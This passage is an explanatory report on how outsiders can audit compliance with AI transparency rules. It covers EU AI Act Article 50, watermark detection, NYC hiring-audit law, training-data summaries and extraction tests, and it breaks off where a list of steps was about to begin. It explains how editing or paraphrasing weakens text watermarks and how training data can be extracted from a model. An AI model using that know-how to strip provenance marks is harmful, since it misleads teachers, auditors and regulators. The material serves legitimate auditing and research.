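Most of the crawlers with published error rates look for cookie banners, which any visitor can see. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also covers things a visitor can't see, such as a hidden mark in an image. It divides five duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it under their own authority. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes them as follows:

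| Duty | Who | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Cases where this is obvious |
| Put a machine-readable mark in generated text, images, audio and video | Provider | Source code, very short outputs, standard editing, output that only machines read |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Deployer | Some law-enforcement uses, as with all five duties |
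| Label deepfakes so that people can see or hear the label | Deployer | A lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical works |
| Label published AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text under human review or editorial control |

All five duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market. An auditor who found an unmarked image in October therefore had to know when its generator was launched to tell whether it should have been marked. The launch date no longer matters for new images, but auditors still need to know when a deepfake was generated, because nobody has to label content generated before 2 August. The date of a post shows only the latest date on which the content could have been generated.

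Several exemptions depend on facts that the content doesn't show. Private individuals don't count as deployers, so the same unlabelled deepfake may be lawful on a hobbyist's account and unlawful on an advertising agency's. A news site doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a qualified person reviewed its substance before publication. A spelling check isn't enough, but a reader can't tell which kind of review took place, so proof that a language model wrote the whole article would not establish a breach.

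According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the exceptions to marking include captions, interface labels and AI-generated translations. An auditor can avoid most questions about whether material must be marked by generating the test material, because the auditor then knows its origin, its date and how much it was edited.

Many of these details come from guidelines, which explain the Act without changing it, and courts may still read the Act differently. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

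### The Code of Practice

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it sets no number for any of these qualities. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished on 10 June 2026, is more specific. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate in July, but following it neither conclusively proves compliance nor creates a legal presumption of it (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, *Watermarking*, 2026).

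Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate and may receive more requests for information. The European Commission's list (2026) had 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. The section on marking had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Firms that sell marking or detection tools can also sign that section, so 103 is not the number of AI generators that mark their output.

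For most content, the Code combines digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. Metadata is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. For free-form text, signatories therefore need only a watermark, and only if the text is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. They must also offer a way to detect their marks, and the different detection systems must work together by 2 February 2027.

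Anyone can check whether a company has signed the Code, but not whether it has done the robustness tests the Code calls for. The detectors are more useful to an outsider because they must let users download a digitally signed result, which would give an auditor a record that the company could hardly dispute later. However, signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts as long as the results are too unreliable for general use.

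### What a crawler can decide about a chatbot notice

The Finnish study by Vesala and colleagues shows how much work it takes to judge a single notice. The researchers visited 21 regional websites and found a working chatbot on 12 of them. They asked each chatbot scripted questions about a cold and about chest pain, first in English and then, after clearing the cookies, in Finnish. They also tried to get medical advice, for example by asking for the best migraine medicine. Based on the answers, they classified two of the chatbots as generative and ten as apparently rule-based.

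A test like this is better at showing that a bot uses AI than that it doesn't. If a bot writes a sensible reply to an unexpected question, it almost certainly runs on a language model. A bot with only canned replies may still use a trained model to choose among them, which would probably make it an AI system under the Act, because the Act's definition depends on whether the software infers its output from the input. The researchers couldn't identify the developer of five of the ten simple bots.

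The language of the test matters too. One of the generative bots recognised the cold only in Finnish and the chest pain only in English, so an auditor who tested it in one language could have misjudged its abilities.

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines came out after the study and settle some of the doubts it raised about wording. They give the example of a chatbot that opens the conversation by mentioning that it is based on AI technology, so the one "AI-powered" greeting in the study would now probably pass. A general statement that services on a website use AI would not pass, nor would a purely technical one such as "this system uses LLMs". Another of the Finnish bots warned that it could make mistakes but didn't mention AI, which wouldn't be enough either if it is an AI system.

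A crawler can apply these rules to most opening notices, but a notice at the start is not always enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be needed in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions. A bot must also disclose that it is an AI when the conversation suggests that the user is confused about this. To test both requirements, an auditor would have to hold long conversations and pretend to be confused. The guidelines don't specify how often reminders should appear, so the auditor would still have to judge whether there were enough.

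Live chats with human staff are harder to judge. If an employee properly reviews an AI's draft and sends it as their own reply, the customer needs no notice. To the customer, this looks the same as an automatic reply, although an answer that arrives in half a second strongly suggests automation. Vesala and colleagues sometimes found it hard to tell whether a person or a bot was answering. A missing notice in such a chat is a good reason for an authority to ask for the chat logs, but it doesn't prove a violation.

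Article 50 also covers phone hotlines, AI agents that write emails and robots. A web crawler will find none of them.

### Labels on images and videos

The online publication Indicator has tested whether social media platforms label AI content as promised. For its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts over three weeks with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app generator. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

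In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

These audits avoid the main weakness of the cookie crawlers. Indicator made all the test posts itself using AI, so it knew that every one should be labelled, and the share labelled directly measures recall. But with no real photographs in the test, the results can't show how often a platform wrongly labels them as AI, and a platform that labelled everything would get a perfect score.

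The percentages also depend on which generators the tester uses. Suppose a platform recognises 90% of images from one generator and 10% from another. A test with equal numbers of each gives 50%. If four in five images come from the first generator, the result is 74%, with no change to the platform. Indicator found that the outcome depended on how it had created the content, which device it had used for the upload and which platform it had posted to. The poor results on Instagram are too clear to be explained by the mix of test content, but a different mix may partly explain small improvements between the two audits.

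Neither audit measured compliance with Article 50, because both took place before it applied and its labelling duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever uses AI professionally to make the deepfake. A platform doesn't become a deployer by hosting the post, although it may have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. The deployer can't rely on the platform or on the hidden mark in the file, because people must be able to perceive the label without a special tool.

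### Where a label gets lost

Whether a platform automatically labels an AI-generated image depends on the generator, how the file reached the platform and the platform itself. If the generator didn't mark the image, the platform may have no marker to read. According to Indicator, images from Meta's website meta.ai didn't seem to carry metadata in C2PA, an industry-standard format for recording how a file was made, even though Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind it.

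A file may also lose its mark before it reaches the platform, because editing software and messaging services can remove metadata, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. This would explain why the device used for an upload can affect the result. Even when the metadata arrives intact, the platform may not show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main developers of C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data and sometimes use it only internally.

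An outsider can often find out where the mark disappeared:

1. Generate an image and read its metadata before doing anything else. If there is none, the generator didn't attach any, though it may have added a hidden watermark.
2. Move the file the way an ordinary user would, for example by saving it to a phone, and read the metadata again. If it has gone, the problem lies on the route.
3. Upload a copy that still has its metadata. If no label appears, the platform either didn't read the metadata or chose not to show a label.

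The last step leaves two possible explanations, and only the platform's own records can distinguish between them. The distinction makes no difference to someone scrolling through a feed, but a regulator who wants the problem fixed needs to know which explanation is correct.

### What 50 image generators put in their files

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, carried out the first of these steps on 50 popular image generators. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. When a generator refused, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the files for metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could find and read each system's documentation.

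The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of 50 systems (38%), and five of these marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten systems from companies that had built their own model used marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Twelve systems relied at least partly on metadata, which is easy to remove. Only four systems (8%) added a visible label automatically, and another five let users choose whether to have one or pay to remove it.

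The study also shows how an image can lose its mark before it reaches the user. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs publish a watermarking tool with their image models, and six apps used that watermark without saying so. The watermark was missing in many other apps built on the same companies' models, so an app maker can't assume that its images will be marked just because the underlying model comes with a watermarking tool.

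The count of hidden watermarks is less certain. Rijsbosch and colleagues could test for only two kinds, because no others had a public detector. Meta, for example, has said that it adds an invisible watermark but has not released the model that reads it. To reduce this problem, the researchers also accepted companies' statements that they used marks, so some of the evidence is unverified. They would still have counted a generator as unmarked if its watermark had no public detector and the company had not disclosed it.

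Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their tests before the Act's duties applied, so the 38% is a baseline and not a compliance rate. The 8% is even further from a compliance rate, because they generally treated the company running the app as the deployer, who has to label deepfakes. When an advertising agency makes a deepfake with someone else's app, the Commission's guidance would probably make the agency responsible, and the agency could add the label afterwards.

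### Detectors from the companies themselves

In August 2026, after the new duties took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers of generative AI to see which offered the public a tool for checking whether a file came from their own systems. Seven appeared to have no such tool. In 243 tests, only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator.

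Indicator describes the seven missing detectors as an apparent breach of current law. This is more convincing for California than for the EU. California's AI Transparency Act has required large providers to offer a detector since the same day. In the EU, signatories of the Code had promised detectors, but systems already on the market had until December to comply with the marking duty. Repeating the test now would be more informative.

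When a detector fails to recognise an image from its own company's generator, either the image has no mark or the detector missed it. An outsider can check for C2PA metadata with independent software, but a secret watermark can only be checked with the company's own detector, which an outsider can't test. Because the duty is to make content both marked and detectable, repeated failures on fresh, unedited files are still good evidence that something is wrong.

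### How a text watermark works

Text is harder to mark than images because it has no pixels to alter slightly. Google has used a method called SynthID-Text to watermark Gemini's text since 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that all Claude models released after 2 August would carry a watermark based on the same approach, with no way for users to switch it off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the mechanism and the angry reaction to the announcement, in which some users cancelled their subscriptions.

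A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text draws several candidates and scores each using a secret key and the preceding tokens, usually four. The scores look random to anyone without the key. SynthID-Text then compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and repeats this until one is left, which it adds to the text. Someone with the key can later recalculate and average the scores of all the tokens in a passage. The average will be higher than in text written without the key.

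The simplest version has one round, two candidates and scores of 0 or 1, each equally likely. Let *C* be the chance that both draws produce the same token. In that case the key has no influence, and the winner scores 1 half of the time. If the candidates differ, at least one of them scores 1 three quarters of the time. The chance that the chosen token scores 1 is therefore

C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

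In unmarked text the chance is 1/2, so the watermark raises it by (1 − *C*)/4, which falls to zero when only one next word is possible. If the model has four equally likely words to choose from, *C* is 0.25 and the chance rises to 69%. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, as it might after "the United States of", *C* is about 0.98 and the chance is only 50.5%.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts because chance alone can produce a high average score over a few dozen tokens. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages. If the model chose among four equally likely options for every token, the detector would catch half of all marked passages at a length of about 40 tokens. If one option had a 99% probability at every token, the detector would need about 55,000 tokens to catch half.

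Real systems use more rounds, which strengthens the signal, and real prose mixes free word choices with forced ones. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With a false alarm rate of 1%, their detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. It therefore missed most of the marked texts at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code starts to require a watermark. Google also supplies a trained detector, which may do better than the plain average they used.

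Watermark detection was hardly better than guessing for computer code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. This isn't a legal failure, because the Commission has excluded source code from the marking duty, although Nemecek and colleagues regard it as a shortfall in what providers owe under the Act.

Editing quickly weakens a watermark's signal. Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five scores. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% of the scores (0.9⁵) stay intact. Delbianco and colleagues point out that the detector cannot separate the intact scores from the spoiled ones, so it has to average over all of them. The signal therefore shrinks to 59% of its original strength, and the detector needs nearly three times as much text (1/0.59²) to compensate.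 Paraphrasing with another model can weaken the signal much further.

### Who can check what a company says about its watermark

Anthropic gave its users several assurances. Nemecek and colleagues sort such statements by the evidence that would settle them for the watermark in actual use:

| Statement about the watermark | Who can settle it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| It adds no hidden characters and no extra tokens | The public | Samples of text and token counts |
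| It doesn't reduce quality | The company, by releasing data | Matching outputs with and without the watermark |
| It survives light editing | The company, by giving access | A detector that reports scores |
| It doesn't identify the customer | An independent auditor | Records of how the company creates and assigns keys |

Anyone can check a reply for hidden characters, such as invisible spaces, by pasting it into a program that lists each character's code. Users who have done this found nothing that contradicts what Anthropic has said. Such samples can't prove that no reply ever contains a hidden character, but thousands of people can easily repeat the check. Counting tokens is a slightly less independent check because the company's own interface reports the count.

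Outsiders can't measure how the watermark affects the quality of Claude's replies, because they would need replies from the same model with the watermark on and off, and users can't turn it off. Comparing a new model with an older, unmarked one wouldn't help, because any difference in quality could come from the model itself.

Nemecek and colleagues made the comparison on the two open models instead. For each of 500 questions, they generated three answers: one with the watermark, one without it using the same random numbers, and another without it using different random numbers. Comparing the two unmarked answers shows how much answers vary without a watermark. A language model that was not told which answer had the watermark preferred the marked one in 50.1% of comparisons for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, with ties counted as half. Statistical measures of the text also differed no more between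 marked and unmarked answers than between two unmarked ones.

The watermark made no measurable difference to Gemma's results on 364 programming problems, but Llama's share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. Nemecek and colleagues describe the reduction as at most three percentage points, but the uncertainty range for Llama extends slightly beyond five.

This is good evidence that the method needn't harm prose. It doesn't show whether the watermark harms Claude's prose, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how strongly it applies the watermark or whether it turns the watermark off for predictable text. Google compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no difference in user feedback, but it ran the test itself and published only overall results. Releasing matched samples would take a company little effort, so outsiders have reason to ask why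 none has.

The assurance that a watermark doesn't identify users depends on how the company assigns keys. The published version of SynthID-Text puts no message about the user into the text. But a company could give every customer a different key, then trace a public text to a customer by trying each key until one fitted, even though the text contained no name or number. Users who suspect Anthropic of doing this can't prove it, and Anthropic can't disprove it by publishing samples.

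Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside test can distinguish one shared watermark key from many separate ones. That may be slightly too strong, because a model should favour the same words whenever the key and the four preceding tokens are the same. Testers with two accounts could collect thousands of replies from each and compare which words the model favours after the same four tokens. A clear difference would suggest separate keys. If the preferences matched, the testers would have learned about only those two accounts on the days they looked, and the company could treat other customers differently.

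An auditor would therefore need records showing how many keys exist, who holds them, when they change and whether they are linked to customer accounts. Access to the model's weights would not replace these records. Auditors already examine key management in other fields where security matters, but Nemecek and colleagues note that no accredited body yet does so for AI watermarks.

### What a negative result means

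A teacher who pastes an essay into a company's detector and finds no watermark can't conclude from this that the student wrote it. The detector checks only for one company's mark, made with particular keys. Delbianco and colleagues explain that text without that mark may come from a person, another company's model, the same company's unmarked models, or a marked model whose output someone rewrote.

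Even without these complications, a negative result is weak evidence that a person wrote a short text. Suppose the teacher has 1,000 unedited essays of 200 tokens each, 500 written by people and 500 by a watermarked model. At the error rates Nemecek and colleagues measured, the detector flags 195 of the AI essays and 5 of the human ones. Of the 800 essays it doesn't flag, the model wrote 305, or 38%.

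Running a text through every company's detector would miss fewer cases but add false alarms. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and their errors were independent, a human-written text would have about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. A genuine watermark doesn't prove that a model wrote the text from scratch. If someone writes an essay and asks Claude to correct the grammar, the corrected version can carry the watermark.

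Google's published detector can return "uncertain" as well as yes or no. Delbianco and colleagues propose separate limits on how often a detector may wrongly attribute a text to a company and how often it may wrongly rule the company out. If the detector could not attribute the text or rule the company out within those limits, the result would count as inconclusive, as it probably would for most short texts.

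An auditor checking the company can learn much more from a negative result than the teacher can. The auditor can ask the model for several hundred long texts, submit them unedited and count how many the detector misses. A second batch, written by people before such models existed, would show how often the detector raises false alarms. If the detector missed nearly all the long, freshly generated texts, the company would need to explain why. If it missed a third, the auditor would have a reliable miss rate but could not clearly judge compliance, because neither Article 50 nor the Code's 200-token rule sets a maximum.

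## Whether outsiders can check hiring tools and training data

Outsiders can't generate a company's hiring decisions or training data the way they can generate watermarked text for a test, so New York City, California and the EU make companies publish documents about them. An outsider can check whether such a document exists and what it covers, but only the company has the facts needed to tell whether it is accurate and, sometimes, whether the company had to publish it.

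### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation costs $500 to $1,500 per day.

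The audit required by Local Law 144 reports an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool shortlists 45% of men and 30% of women, the women's ratio is 0.30/0.45, or 0.67. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply with the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

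Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. Under the city's rules, described in *Null Compliance* (2024), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers buy the same software for scoring CVs, the law could apply to one and not the other. It applies if an employer weights the score at 40% and the interview and a work sample at 30% each, but not if the score gets 30% and the other two get 35% each. Neither candidates nor an auditor with full access to the software could detect this difference.

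### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites in autumn 2023 as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study covers 391 employers, of which 18 had published a bias audit and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

It would be wrong to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. There are several possible reasons for a missing audit, and they have different legal consequences:

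| Why an outsider finds no audit | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
| It uses a covered tool but doesn't know about the law, or is still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool and has an audit, but keeps the results private | Yes |
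| It has posted the audit where the searcher didn't find it | Perhaps, because the summary must be easy to find |

The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. If only the 14 employers that published an audit used covered tools, none of the 267 was breaking the duty to publish, but if all 267 used them, 95% were. Researchers can't narrow this range from the websites alone. Cookie banners are easier to audit because a crawler can detect both the missing banner and the tracking that requires one.

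Asking the employers helped only a little. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, which the researchers had no way to check. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Two supplied audits that the search had missed, so some of the other missing audits may also have been online. Students also submitted many false leads, and only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audits were audits.

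Employers with bad results also have a reason to hide them. If each day counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected candidates win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Published audits are therefore probably a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general.

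### Same audits, different findings

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits.

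The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, so the gap probably comes mostly from how carefully each side read the documents. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible breaches concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Careful readers can evidently find a lot in these documents without inside access.

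Still, 17 possible breaches among 32 companies don't amount to a 53% violation rate, because one company may account for several of them and the department declined to commit to investigating them all. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, also explain that the department took the companies' names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that listed companies with published audits. The review therefore provides no evidence about employers that published no audit.

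The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because the department relied mainly on complaints, and three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Rejected candidates are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know was used.

In response to the review, the department agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. A demonstration could show how much weight a recruiter gives a score, which outsiders most need to know. But the department refused to set up a process for finding possible violations without waiting for complaints. It may have become more willing since. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and expects more aggressive enforcement, though this concerns all of the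 department's work. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. If that study counted the employers who use covered tools, researchers could finally estimate a compliance rate.

### What a correct audit can hide

An audit can follow the rules and still give a misleading picture. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for bias audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and collected 44 reports covering 116 of them. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but the auditors had left out the many applicants who had not stated their sex or race.

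Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 400 say they are men, 400 say they are women and 200 don't say. The tool selects 200 of the men (50%) and 168 of the women (42%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If the other 200 are 100 men, 50 of them selected, and 100 women, 30 of them selected, the rates for all applicants are 50% and 39.6%, and the ratio falls to 0.79. Even if the published audit mentions the 200 missing people, a reader can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

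For tools that score candidates, the audit required by law compares the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could have equal groups by that measure and still interview almost no women, and only the employer knows what cutoff it uses.

Even finding old audits is difficult. The city keeps no public collection, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting each year's audit at the same web address, which erased the previous one. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared from the web before they had properly saved it.

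### Testing the software without the employer

Outsiders can test some hiring software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each application, with names and pronouns that suggested a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. The models then rated the versions from 1 to 5.

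On average the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates moderately higher than white ones, although some models showed much smaller differences by race. Because the versions were otherwise identical, differences in the candidates' qualifications can't explain the results. An impact ratio doesn't rule out that explanation, because one group of real applicants may be better qualified than another.

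The test is still weak evidence about any particular employer. As far as the researchers knew, the school district didn't use a language model to screen applicants, so they wrote the instructions themselves. An employer might use a different model, give it different instructions or remove the names first. If it removed the names, this test would find no difference, even if the model could still infer candidates' sex or race from other details and treat them differently as a result. Other studies with similar methods have found differences in the opposite direction. The models tested here are also now more than two years old.

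Gaebler and colleagues also calculated impact ratios from GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants received a rating of 5 more often than white applicants, but received a 4 or higher less often. These differences were statistically uncertain, but they illustrate how the same ratings can appear to favour different groups depending on the score an employer requires.

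An outsider could instead send matched fictitious applications to a real employer, as researchers studying human recruiters have done for at least fifty years. This would test the whole hiring process, including the employer's own instructions and cut-off, but it couldn't show whether a program or a person rejected the candidate. The results might therefore support a discrimination claim without showing that the employer needed a bias audit.

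### Summaries of training data

Providers of general-purpose AI models also have to publish a summary of the content they used for training, under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act. The AI Office's template covers public and private datasets, material scraped from websites, data from users, synthetic data, and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models already on the market at that time.

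California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a similar overview. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the overview covers the sources and size of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

These documents matter because copyright holders cannot inspect the training data. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, calls the EU summary their only routine source for checking whether a provider respected their opt-outs. But neither law requires a list of individual works, so a novelist may learn that a model trained on books but not whether it trained on hers.

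### Scoring completeness

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to grade the EU summaries by splitting the template into 242 small checks. For example, whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives a contact address are separate checks. Each check earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points, weighted by importance. The results combine into a score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can easily find and understand it).

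By January 2026, a search had found only four training-data summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The researchers also graded a data card for Microsoft's Phi-4, which had a similar structure.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
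| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 (data card) | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

The grading works well for finding gaps. Microsoft left whole sections out of its card and answered one question about the training data with a general assurance that it follows the law. But Microsoft hadn't labelled the card as the summary required by the AI Act, so its low score doesn't prove a breach. One person graded each summary and another checked the result, but the scores would be more convincing if two people had graded each summary independently.

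Accuracy is much harder to grade. The evaluators could notice an answer in the wrong field or an inconsistency, but they had no training data to check the answers against. Bria stated in its summary that it used only licensed data. The template requires little further detail in that case, and the summary scored 100% in every section on data sources, a score it would have received even if the statement were false.

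Under this method, a provider can score higher by falsely denying that it used synthetic data. The evaluator skips the follow-up questions after a denial, while a provider that admits using synthetic data has to answer them and can lose points for a vague description. This is a sensible way to grade honest companies, but a regulator shouldn't treat a high score as a reason to skip an inspection.

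Shen and colleagues explain why questioning the model won't settle most of these points. Its answers can't show whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the company correctly reported its payments to data workers. Complaints from workers and suppliers may be the best way to discover false statements about either. A dataset the company left out is also hard to find, because an outsider would first have to guess what to look for.

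They describe a form of access that would help the novelist, in which anyone could submit a document and the company would say whether it was in the training data. The company could still lie, so this would work best with verification queries, which in this case are documents that the auditor already knows the company used or could not have used.

### What developers write about the AI Act

Many smaller developers publish models on Hugging Face, where each model, dataset or app can have a documentation page called a card. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about 4.2 million cards they collected in September 2026. Only 1,394 (0.03%) referred to the AI Act in a relevant way.

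The search matched 2,000 cards, but about 30% were false hits or not in English. It also matched 1,259 descriptions of changes to files, of which only 132 were relevant. The main cause of false matches was the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

Of the 1,394 relevant cards, 1,129 made a statement about compliance or responsibility, often in only a sentence or two. Some owners said their model complied, while others said users were responsible for complying. Few explained how they had met a requirement. An outsider can count these statements but can do little to verify them.

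In nine cards, the owners argued that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One wrote that the Act covers only models whose training took more than 10²³ computing operations. That figure comes from non-binding guidelines, and the Act contains no such threshold for general-purpose models. As with New York's hiring law, the people who would have to follow a rule often decide whether it applies.

The 0.03% also doesn't measure compliance, because many of these projects aren't general-purpose models and a developer can comply with the Act without naming it on a card. Open-source developers are exempt from some duties, but those who provide general-purpose models still have to publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. To measure compliance, a researcher would have to identify the models the Act covers and then look for those documents.

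Users can report problems in the discussion pages, but they rarely do. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions alleging a breach of the Act, ten of them started by one user. In three cases, other people reported that user as a spammer.

### Looking for training data inside a model

The novelist can also look for evidence of her book in the model itself. One method is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on, so the tester averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token and checks whether the result is above a threshold.

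Choosing the threshold is difficult because models also assign high probabilities to clichés and standard legal phrases. The tester needs comparable texts that were definitely not in the training data. A newspaper could use articles published after the training ended, but its older articles might score higher even if the model wasn't trained on them, because the training data contains more about older events. The test also usually requires access to the model's probabilities, which many chatbots don't show.

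As with crawlers, a flag proves less when real cases are rare. Suppose a test flags 20% of the texts that were in the training data and 1% of those that weren't. A newspaper runs it on 1,000 of its articles:

| Articles really in the training data | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 of its articles with a test for whether a model trained on them, and the test wrongly flags 1% of articles the model never trained on. If the test flags 200 articles, the newspaper has strong evidence that the model trained on many of them. If it flags 20, about half of the flags are probably false, and the newspaper can't tell which. Both conclusions depend on the 1% rate being accurate for this newspaper's articles. If the newspaper's style is unusually predictable, the rate could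 be several times higher.

Extraction gives more direct evidence. The tester gives the model the beginning of a text, asks it to continue, and compares the output with the original. A few words can match by chance, but a long passage almost never will. Even if the model had a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would produce 50 correct tokens in a row less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

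Before treating a match as evidence about training, the tester has to rule out that the chatbot found the passage on the web or in the conversation. A long match then shows that the model almost certainly trained on that passage, but not where the developer got it. A page from a novel may have come from a licensed copy, a pirated one or a review that quoted it. The match alone therefore doesn't prove copyright infringement, but it could contradict a published document. If a developer says it used only licensed books, and a publisher that has never sold a licence extracts a whole chapter of one of its novels, that would cast doubt on the developer's claim.

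Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can memorise a text without repeating it, and that even determined attackers can't extract everything in the training data. The developer may also filter out long quotations. In the newspaper example, the test misses 80% of the articles in the training data, so an article it doesn't flag might well have been used.

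Shen and colleagues add that overlapping sources make the results of both methods harder to interpret. The same news agency report may appear on hundreds of websites, and a model that repeats it could have learned it from any of them.

### Websites that mark their own text

A website owner can avoid the problem of overlapping sources by showing every visitor a slightly different text. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, used this idea to find out which scrapers (crawlers that copy web pages) supply which chatbots. A canary token is a distinctive detail planted so that its owner will recognise it if it turns up elsewhere. The experiment had four steps:

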